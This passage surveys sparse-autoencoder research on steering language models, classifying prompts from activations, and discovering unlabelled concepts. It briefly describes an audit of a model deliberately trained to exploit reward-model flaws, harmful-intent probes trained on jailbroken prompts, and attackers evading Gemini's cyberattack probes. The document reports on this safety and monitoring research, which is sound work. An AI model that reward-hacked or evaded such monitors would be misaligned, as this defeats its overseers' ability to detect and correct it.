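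With ReFT-r1, researchers still have to specify each concept in advance and train on it separately. Each run takes little enough compute that Wu and colleagues trained directions for all 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope list, using both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, and released them as labelled dictionaries. Another concept can be added without retraining the others, whereas a new SAE's latents must all be trained together.

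### Wrong labels

If a latent responds to the word "bank" in legal contracts but its automatic description is "finance", it will lose points on AxBench for failing to detect or produce finance in general. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs score low partly because the descriptions tend to cover individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

SAE-A tests this objection by choosing latents without using their descriptions. It records each latent's highest activation on every training text and picks the latent with the best AUROC. On the test texts, this raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine tenths of the gap to difference-in-means. Most of the SAE's poor detection result therefore came from using the wrong latent. Even so, the best of thousands of latents did no better than an average over the same 144 examples.

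Choosing the latent from labelled data did not improve steering. It scored 0.157, against 0.165 when the latent was chosen by its description. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the dictionary contains a latent that both detects and produces the concept but the description points to the wrong one. There could still be latents that steer well but are not the best at detecting the concept.

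The smaller model's SAEs may also be at a disadvantage because they were trained on its base version, while the benchmark used the instruction-tuned version. But this probably matters little, since SAE scores were about as low for the larger model, which had no such mismatch.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better labels for latents. They matched latents to tags such as "baseball" on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it was active, then checked how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best matches per website and steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents.

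On several of the websites, the SAE latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better. The researchers also reproduced the low scores for 100 random latents using the latents' automatic descriptions, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from a different judge or other setup details. This is good evidence that SAEs contain many latents that steer much better than the AxBench averages suggest.

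Jørgensen and Hansen's result doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards a concept chosen in advance, because their method keeps only the concepts that some latent matches well. AxBench tests 500 specified concepts and counts the failures. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent and used SAEs with 131,000 latents. They noticed that the AxBench judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to an answer that clearly contained the concept, which would set that answer's overall score to 0.

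### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A latent can respond to a concept without making the model produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a latent at layer 8 of a Gemma model that is active on the word "primary". Steering weakly with it had no visible effect, and steering strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair at layer 22 rarely responded to the words it promotes, but at the right strength it made the model describe a girl with messy hair.

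To find latents of the second kind, the researchers take the 20 tokens that each latent promotes most, which they compute in the same way as Gerlach. They then give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly. If the best-ranked of the 20 tokens has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V)p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. Computing it takes about six seconds per latent and requires no labelled texts. An input score measures how often the tokens that activate a latent are among the 20 tokens it promotes. In random samples of latents from every layer of the two Gemma models, input scores were high mostly in early layers and output scores mostly in late ones, and few latents scored high on both.

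SAE-A could improve detection so much without improving steering because it picks latents by what activates them, and those latents usually don't have a strong effect on the output.

Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B and dropped the concepts whose latents had low output scores. The last two rows repeat results from Wu and colleagues.

| Latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
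| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench, all latents | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| AxBench, ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The strictest filter raised the paper's own unfiltered score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. The paper describes the gain as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but it compares its filtered scores with the original AxBench scores, which were much lower than its own unfiltered ones.

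Part of the difference comes from how the two studies average ratings. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five answers. Suppose one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. Arad and colleagues also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and partly different instructions, so their 0.470 at layer 31 is not evidence that the SAE beat ReFT-r1's 0.401.

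The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts. In the random samples, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of latents, while ReFT-r1's score is an average over all 500 concepts, including the difficult ones. A latent that works well for hair doesn't help a researcher who wants to steer towards nostalgia. Gerlach's steering vectors are a better test in this respect because they covered all 500 concepts for layer 31. Their score of 0.351 was still below ReFT-r1's.

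Easily understood latents are not necessarily useful for steering. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the group behind OpenAI's persona study) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured how well a language model could predict each latent's activity from its description, and how well the latents steered. The SAEs' rankings on the two measures had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so in about 65 percent of pairs the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

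The same study proposes another way to choose latents. Let C be the average of −log p over the k most likely next tokens. The researchers amplify a latent and keep it if C changes a lot in either direction, regardless of which tokens those are. In Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with this measure. In the 9B model, the scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. The averages with this measure are 41 and 13 percent higher than with the output score, and 37 percent higher in the third model, Qwen 2.5 3B, but the abstract reports an improvement of 52.52 percent. The method also tests several groups of latents and keeps the best group for each SAE, which probably makes the selected latents look somewhat better than they are.

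### Using an SAE to clean a concept direction

An SAE may help to separate a concept from the accidental differences in its labelled data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start by scoring each latent with

s = |m⁺ − m⁻| / (σ⁺² + σ⁻²)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are its average values on examples with and without the concept, and σ⁺² and σ⁻² are the variances. A latent scores well if it differs between the two groups and varies little within each. The researchers multiply the values of the k best latents by a factor between 10 and 100, leave the others alone, rebuild the activations and add back the reconstruction error. They then compute difference-in-means or train a probe on the new activations.

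The effect on difference-in-means is easy to work out. Everything except the k chosen latents cancels, so if v is the original vector, M the factor and Δfᵢ the difference in a latent's average value between the two groups, the new vector is

v′ = v + (M − 1)(Δf₁d₁ + … + Δfₖdₖ)

The method keeps all the accidental differences in v but makes them relatively smaller by adding a large multiple of the chosen decoder directions. With a factor of 100, the result may be closer to a steering vector built from SAE latents than to the original average.

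The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is how much steering increases the share of answers that show the intended behaviour, so it is negative if steering reduces that share.

| Concept | Probe | Probe with SAE | Difference-in-means | Difference-in-means with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
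| Preferring immediate rewards | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Sentiment of tweets | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 percent (these are percentage points), but the gain for corrigibility with difference-in-means was only 2 points, or one prompt out of 50. The SAE version did better in all twelve comparisons, but it also had more settings to tune. The researchers tried seven values of k and five factors, and this tuning could account for some of the smaller gains. The 16-point gain for political speech is harder to explain this way, although the answers there also became less relevant to the topic.

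They also amplified latents outside the chosen set to check whether the choice of latents matters. This generally lowered the success rate, though sometimes it made little difference. A concept may be spread over more latents than the k they selected.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found evidence for this in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked latents by how much they differed between positive and negative examples, and built a steering vector from the top 100. When they replaced the lower half of these with random latents from slightly further down the ranking, some of the new vectors steered better. One reason may be feature splitting, since only some of the latents for a split concept may rank highly. Their method therefore adds latents whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones.

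Liu and colleagues compared vectors built this way with the difference-in-means vectors of contrastive activation addition. In Llama 2 7B, the best SAE vector made text more positive in 67 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for contrastive activation addition. In Gemma 2 2B, it did so in 51 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent. But on the task of settling a conflict between a given text and the model's own knowledge, contrastive activation addition was marginally ahead in Gemma, at 60.3 percent against 60.1. The comparison favored the SAE vectors because the researchers tried eight versions of them, and the best of the eight would look good partly by luck.

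### Results from 2026

By 2026, learned vectors had greatly improved on ReFT-r1. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of its learned vectors scored 0.903, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1, 0.322 for difference-in-means and 0.191 for the SAE. The low scores in the original benchmark therefore come largely from how researchers computed the vectors, rather than from a limit on what adding a vector to the residual stream can do.

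The paper's best method, A-PSR, intervenes at all layers and adjusts the strength at each token. It beat prompting at layer 20 of both models by expressing the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model this made the answers noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a small trained component called a shift adapter came within 6 percent of LoRA's steering performance on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, although LoRA separated the concepts from the negative examples better.

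The AxBench score counts only two kinds of damage, loss of fluency and loss of relevance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same 500 concepts and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. For their new training data, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 write both answers in each pair in response to the same instruction, which removes the difference between writers in the original data.

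No activation steering method tested expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. In Gemma 2 9B, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but worsened the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. Methods that learn their intervention generally balanced concept expression and side effects better than those that compute it without optimisation, such as difference-in-means and SAE latents. With prompts in other languages, steering often still produced the concept, but it reduced fluency and relevance more.

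Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, turned to concepts that a single direction may not be able to represent. "Animals", for example, includes cats, eagles and salmon, and good steering should be able to produce all of them. The researchers tested ten methods on six such concepts in four models. Several of the methods describe a concept as a region of activation space, made up of a central point and a few directions in which activations can vary around it. The researchers pick random points s in the region and move the model's activation part of the way there:

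x′ = (1 − α)x + αs

Regions with a central point steered more reliably, and covered more of the concept, than single directions or regions centred on zero. Most of the advantage came from the central point rather than the directions chosen around it. That point is the average activation over examples of the concept, so averaging labelled activations again accounted for much of the improvement. The SAE version used the decoder directions of several selected latents and had no central point. As in AxBench, no method consistently outperformed prompting.

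## Classifying text from activations and from latents

AxBench tested single latents as detectors, and even the latent that best fitted the labelled examples did slightly worse than difference-in-means. A classifier can also combine several latents. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe on k of them,

p = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b)

There was good reason to expect probes on latents to beat probes on residual activations when labels are scarce or wrong, or when texts differ from those in the training data. A probe on a residual activation has thousands of weights, enough to fit many chance patterns in its training data. If a few latents match the concept, a probe restricted to them should be less prone to this.

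### Anthropic's trial of 2024

The first results were mildly encouraging. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs trained on extra biology text. They max-pooled each latent, taking its highest value anywhere in the prompt. They asked readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

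Classifiers on latents matched or slightly outperformed those on raw activations for synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on the one human dataset. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, where they had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for classifiers on raw activations.

The latents also exposed a fault in the training data. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The researchers attached three such instructions to each of 300 harmful prompts, and both kinds of classifier then rated almost all of the prompts harmless. The raw-activation classifier had therefore learned the same false cue, but nobody could have seen this from its weights. Phrases suggested by its most heavily weighted coordinates,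 such as "Thanks so much for your help!", caused this error far less often. This comparison is weak, though, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning.

### 113 datasets and four hard settings

A single task can't show whether latents are generally useful for classification. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Some are easy, such as detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are harder, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. Three involve detecting happiness, sadness or worry in a tweet.

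Most of their results use activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. For the raw activations, they used five methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

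Their main measure, the "quiver of arrows", asks whether a researcher who already has the five baseline methods would gain anything from adding SAE probes. The researcher picks whichever method has the best AUROC on validation data, then uses it on the test data. The gain is

Δ = (test AUROC of the pick when SAE probes are available) − (test AUROC of the pick when they are not)

If a baseline still scores highest on validation, Δ is zero. Δ is negative if an SAE probe scores highest on validation but does worse on test than the baseline it replaces. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation and 0.92 on test, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90, the researcher would switch to the SAE probe and the test score would fall by 0.02.

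This prevents the common mistake of training probes on dozens of SAEs and reporting the best test score. But it is slightly unfair to SAEs, because each extra probe is another chance for a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression in direct comparisons.

When classes were balanced and each task had up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain, because an SAE loses some information and a probe with plenty of data needs little help. They expected SAEs to do better in the four harder settings.

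| Setting | What the researchers changed | What they compared | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pick with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Pick with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression | No average gain |
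| Shifted test data | Test texts for eight tasks, for example by translation | One SAE probe and logistic regression | Often worse |

The researchers could not use the quiver in the last two settings because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. In the smallest datasets, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, so the result for those datasets mostly shows that an SAE probe is no better as a default choice. They repeated the first three settings on Llama 3.1 8B and again found no improvement.

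A latent can fail on shifted data. A latent for "living room" recognised the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase. Not every latent or SAE has this limitation, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and the latents in Anthropic's bioweapons trial worked across languages. But the description of the living-room latent did not indicate that it was limited to English.

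Kantamneni and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 rank the latents in three of these probes by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks and did not help in the third. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were probably not the main problem, and the relevant ones also worked poorly on the shifted data.

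### Advantages that a better baseline removed

Anthropic had used max-pooling, whereas the main experiments on the 113 datasets used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets to see whether this difference explained the different results. The SAE probes' win rate against last-token baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent.

The baseline was now at a disadvantage, because it read one token while the SAE probe read all of them. Max-pooling each coordinate of the raw activations, as Anthropic had done, worked poorly, so Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained an attention probe, which computes

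score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …

where xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(q·xₜ). The probe learns q, which determines the tokens it reads, and v, which determines what it looks for there. When both sides could choose between the last token and all tokens, the SAE probes won on 8.7 percent of the datasets. Most of their apparent advantage had come from the weak baseline, though a little of it remained.

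In two other cases, SAEs seemed to have an advantage in finding faults in datasets. One was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that was active on ungrammatical text was also active on some sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. The researchers later found the same problem, including the tobacco sentence, by examining the mistakes of an ordinary logistic probe, so finding it did not require an SAE.

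The latent's one remaining advantage was that it agreed with the language models considerably more often than the logistic probe did on the mislabelled sentences. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. A classifier with one latent has too few parameters to learn the labelling errors, which probably helped it on the mislabelled sentences and hurt it on the rest.

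The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it was also most active on punctuation. Probes on raw activations can evidently be interpreted this way too, although websites such as Neuronpedia make it easier for latents.

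### Harmful intent in new kinds of prompt

In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied in depth how to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including in kinds of prompt absent from the classifier's training data. They expected sparse probes to do better on those unfamiliar kinds.

The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Others appeared in harmless prompts that asked only how many words the request contained, or told the model to ignore it. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as repeating the request in capital letters.

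A linear probe on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 latents, a k-sparse probe fitted them and did nearly as well on other prompts of the same kinds, but it was clearly worse on the new kinds, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

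One possible reason for the gap to the linear probe was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had not seen any replies written by the chat model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the SAEs on real chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs only on chat data gave similar results, as did several variations on fine-tuning.

### Information lost in the reconstruction

A k-sparse probe can fail because k is too small or because the SAE has lost something. To separate these explanations, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂. If e is the reconstruction error and w holds the weights of a probe, then

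w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

w·x̂ = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·c

where c is the decoder's constant term. The second line shows that a probe on the reconstruction uses every active latent, so a small k can't be what limits it. It also has as many weights as a probe on the original activation. The only thing it lacks is e, so if it does worse, the error must contain something useful for the task.

The table shows how much worse it did than a probe on the original activations.

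| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar kinds of prompt but not on new ones. The two-dimensional example with joy and exclamation marks shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe has to detect exclamation in texts where joy is always 2. Without exclamation, the activation and its reconstruction are both (2, 0). With exclamation at 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.866) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The reconstruction leaves out the exclamation mark, but a probe trained on reconstructions can still detect it perfectly from the lower joy reading. On a new text with joy at 1.5 and no exclamation, the reconstruction is also (1.5, 0), so this probe wrongly detects exclamation. A logistic probe trained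 on the original activations would classify the new text correctly.

In its earlier trial, Anthropic had also found useful information in the reconstruction error. Classifiers trained on the error alone did about as well as those trained on latents or raw activations, and adding the error to the latents closed the gap where latents had done worse. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cause was shrinkage, which leaves a little of each concept in the error. Shrinkage is less likely to explain DeepMind's result, because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which doesn't cause it.

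*SynthSAEBench* (2026) confirms the gap on artificial activations, where the researchers know exactly which features are present. Logistic probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Every label here matches a real feature, so poorly chosen labels can't explain the SAE's lower score. However, the probes were trained on well over a million labelled activations, far more than anyone would collect for a concept such as harmful intent. Newer SAE designs have not clearly narrowed the gap so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones were slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

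### Whether a known concept is a fair test

One reader of DeepMind's update objected that the test favours the linear probe by design. People define the concept, then clean and label the examples, and a probe trained on those labels is close to the best possible tool for finding that concept. The SAE computes its latents from the same activations, so they can't contain extra information. The model may also represent a slightly different concept of harm from the benchmark's. A latent for the model's concept would then score lower, even though it would be more useful for understanding the model. The reader suggested testing predictions of the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

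This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way of studying models, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect harmful prompts. It also doesn't fully answer DeepMind's result, because the researchers had expected the latents to generalise better, not to contain more information. Smith and colleagues became less sure of this afterwards. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a latent can represent a false cue as cleanly as a real one.

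They also gave a reason their results might understate the value of SAEs. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's score of 0.999 partly depends on what the latents revealed. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although the punctuation example suggests they could have.

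Classifiers trained on latents still need this kind of inspection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that those trained on latents also learn shortcuts from their datasets.

Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in the same discussion that SAEs are most valuable when no available data separates the intended concept from a false cue. His example was a classifier that had learned to use gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. Once a researcher knows about the problem, they can find the latents for gender and remove them without examples labelled for gender. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also worked well on this task, which weakens the example as evidence. Another participant doubted that the situation would often arise, since a researcher could put the same effort into collecting better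 data.

DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research, though it expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where no labels exist yet.

### Probes in commercial systems

SAE probes did perform better in a system for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector the two companies built to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, they trained it on synthetic messages. They tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The probes used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

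The SAE probes found a larger share of the personal details in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. They also lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real data. Rakuten then deployed them. But a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many details as the SAE probes when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted.

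Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in those studies. The SAE was fairly small, with 32,768 latents, so it may have split concepts less finely. The probes also had to classify each token rather than a whole prompt, and much of the text was in Japanese, which the model handles less well. The language explanation has some support, because the SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data. Outsiders can't check the main result because the real messages are private, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Still, the result is a plausible exception to the pattern in the other studies.

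Google uses probes on raw activations in the version of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their biggest difficulty was long prompts. An ordinary probe averages its readings over all tokens, so 50 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 10,000 account for only half a percent of the average. They therefore designed a probe called MultiMax, which uses only the highest readings:

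score = (highest v₁·y in the prompt) + (highest v₂·y in the prompt) + …

where y is a token's activation after it has passed through a small neural network, and the probe learns the directions v₁, v₂ and so on. This probe handled long prompts better even after training only on short ones. Training directly on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much.

The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers made even fewer errors by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 percent to Flash, although the error bars were wide. Attackers who adapted to the defence could still get past it. The near-perfect score on harmful intent in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will work in a public system, where prompts vary much more and some users try to avoid detection.

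*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that probes were more accurate when a prompt first told the model what to look for, much as in the LAT method for reading vectors.

The main problem in detecting rare misbehaviour may be a lack of positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained linear, attention and SAE probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using every available negative example, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

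They also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives with generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, most probes got worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated messages, but the SAE probes kept improving. Together with the Rakuten result, this suggests that latents may be more useful when the training data is synthetic. In Anthropic's trial, however, the classifiers also learned from synthetic prompts, and raw activations did slightly better on the human data.

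## Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Difference-in-means and linear probes did at least as well as SAE latents in most of the detection tests, but they need labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs may be worse than simple methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones, and that this explains the mixed results on SAEs.

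### Concepts as inputs and as answers

AxBench and the 113 classification tasks start with a concept, such as "basketball player", that the method has to detect or produce. A discovery task starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method has to find the concept that answers it. "Unknown" here only means that the researcher couldn't have named the answer in advance. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it attracts clicks.

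Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovering concepts than in detecting them. A latent that misses half of all surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to consider surprise as an answer. A person or a language model can then label the headlines for surprise, and the researcher can test the idea without using the latent again. The same test can show that a latent's description is wrong. It can't reveal a concept that has no latent, because nothing would lead the researcher to test for that concept.

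Researchers who have a list of latents also have to find the interesting ones. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that this is now the main difficulty, rather than learning the latents. Their tool, Concept Explorer, places latents with similar descriptions near each other on a map and lets the user zoom in from broad groups to single latents. In SmolLM2, they used it to get from a large punctuation group to a rare latent for dashes and list markers. They didn't compare the tool with ordinary search, and it isn't clear what question finding that latent helps answer. OpenAI's researchers had a more useful way to search for the cause of emergent misalignment, because they could rank latents by how much fine-tuning had changed them.

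Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two positive examples. One is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". As soon as the model had written that line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggests that the model had already planned the end of the next line. The other is a method for generating hypotheses from text. Peng and all four co-authors developed this method, so part of their evidence comes from their own work.

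### An audit for a hidden objective

Looking for a model's hidden objective is a natural test of the argument, because the auditor doesn't know what to label. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned about these flaws from invented documents, which described, for example, a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

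Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. With only one team in that position, it's hard to say how much of the difference came from access. Since the three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the experiment also can't show how much each one helped.

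The successful teams used SAEs alongside behavioural tests and searches of the training data. To trace a strange answer to its source, an auditor can look at which SAE latents are active on the answer, then find the training documents that activate the same latents. This can lead to the documents about reward models even if the auditor never suspected that they existed. However, semantic search, which finds documents close in meaning to a query, also worked well for finding them. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs can help uncover an unknown objective, but it is weak evidence that an auditor with the training data needs an SAE.

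### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) compared an SAE with other methods for discovering what in a text predicts an outcome. The outcomes were which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant reviewer gives, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to.

An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into one vector of 1,536 numbers. The researchers train a TopK SAE with roughly a thousand latents on these vectors rather than on residual activations. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain. For each of these, they give GPT-4o ten texts that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and prompt it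 to describe the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines which mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks.

The regression selects a latent, but the hypothesis concerns its description, which may fit the latent badly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power this can cost. Let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1, and let Z be 1 for texts that activate the latent and 0 for the rest. The latent's separation score is

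S(Z) = |mean of Y where Z = 1 − mean of Y where Z = 0|

If Ẑ marks the texts that fit the description, then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

where m is the lower of the precision and recall with which Ẑ matches Z, and q is the lower of the shares of texts with Ẑ = 0 and with Z = 0. Suppose a latent is active on 10 percent of texts and has a separation score of 0.2. If precision and recall are both 90 percent, the description's score is at least 0.2 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.09. At 80 percent, the limit guarantees nothing. The significant headline hypotheses had scores between 0.09 and 0.26, so the theorem is a good reason to want accurate descriptions but would often give only a weak guarantee in practice.

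The researchers used each of four methods to generate 20 hypotheses for each collection. They then used GPT-4o-mini to check which new texts fitted each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as significant if it still helped to predict the outcome in a regression that included the other 19.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
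| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it directly for hypotheses, then asks for more after showing it examples that the earlier hypotheses predicted incorrectly. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. BERTopic sorts the texts into topics.

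The SAE's lead was smaller when the researchers measured how well all 20 hypotheses together predicted the outcome. On headlines, the AUROC was 0.69 for the SAE and 0.65 for HypoGeniC. On reviews, HypoGeniC was slightly ahead, explaining 78 percent of the variance in ratings compared with the SAE's 76 percent. But one of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses was that the reviewer expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. The SAE's hypotheses about bad reviews were more informative, such as that they mention food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

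The comparison is somewhat unfair to HypoGeniC, which used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while the SAE method used the stronger GPT-4o for its descriptions. HypoGeniC also worked from at most 20,000 reviews or speeches, because its cost grows with the number of texts. Running it on all 200,000 reviews would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about a dollar and 20 minutes for the SAE. A better language model might propose better hypotheses, but would widen this cost difference.

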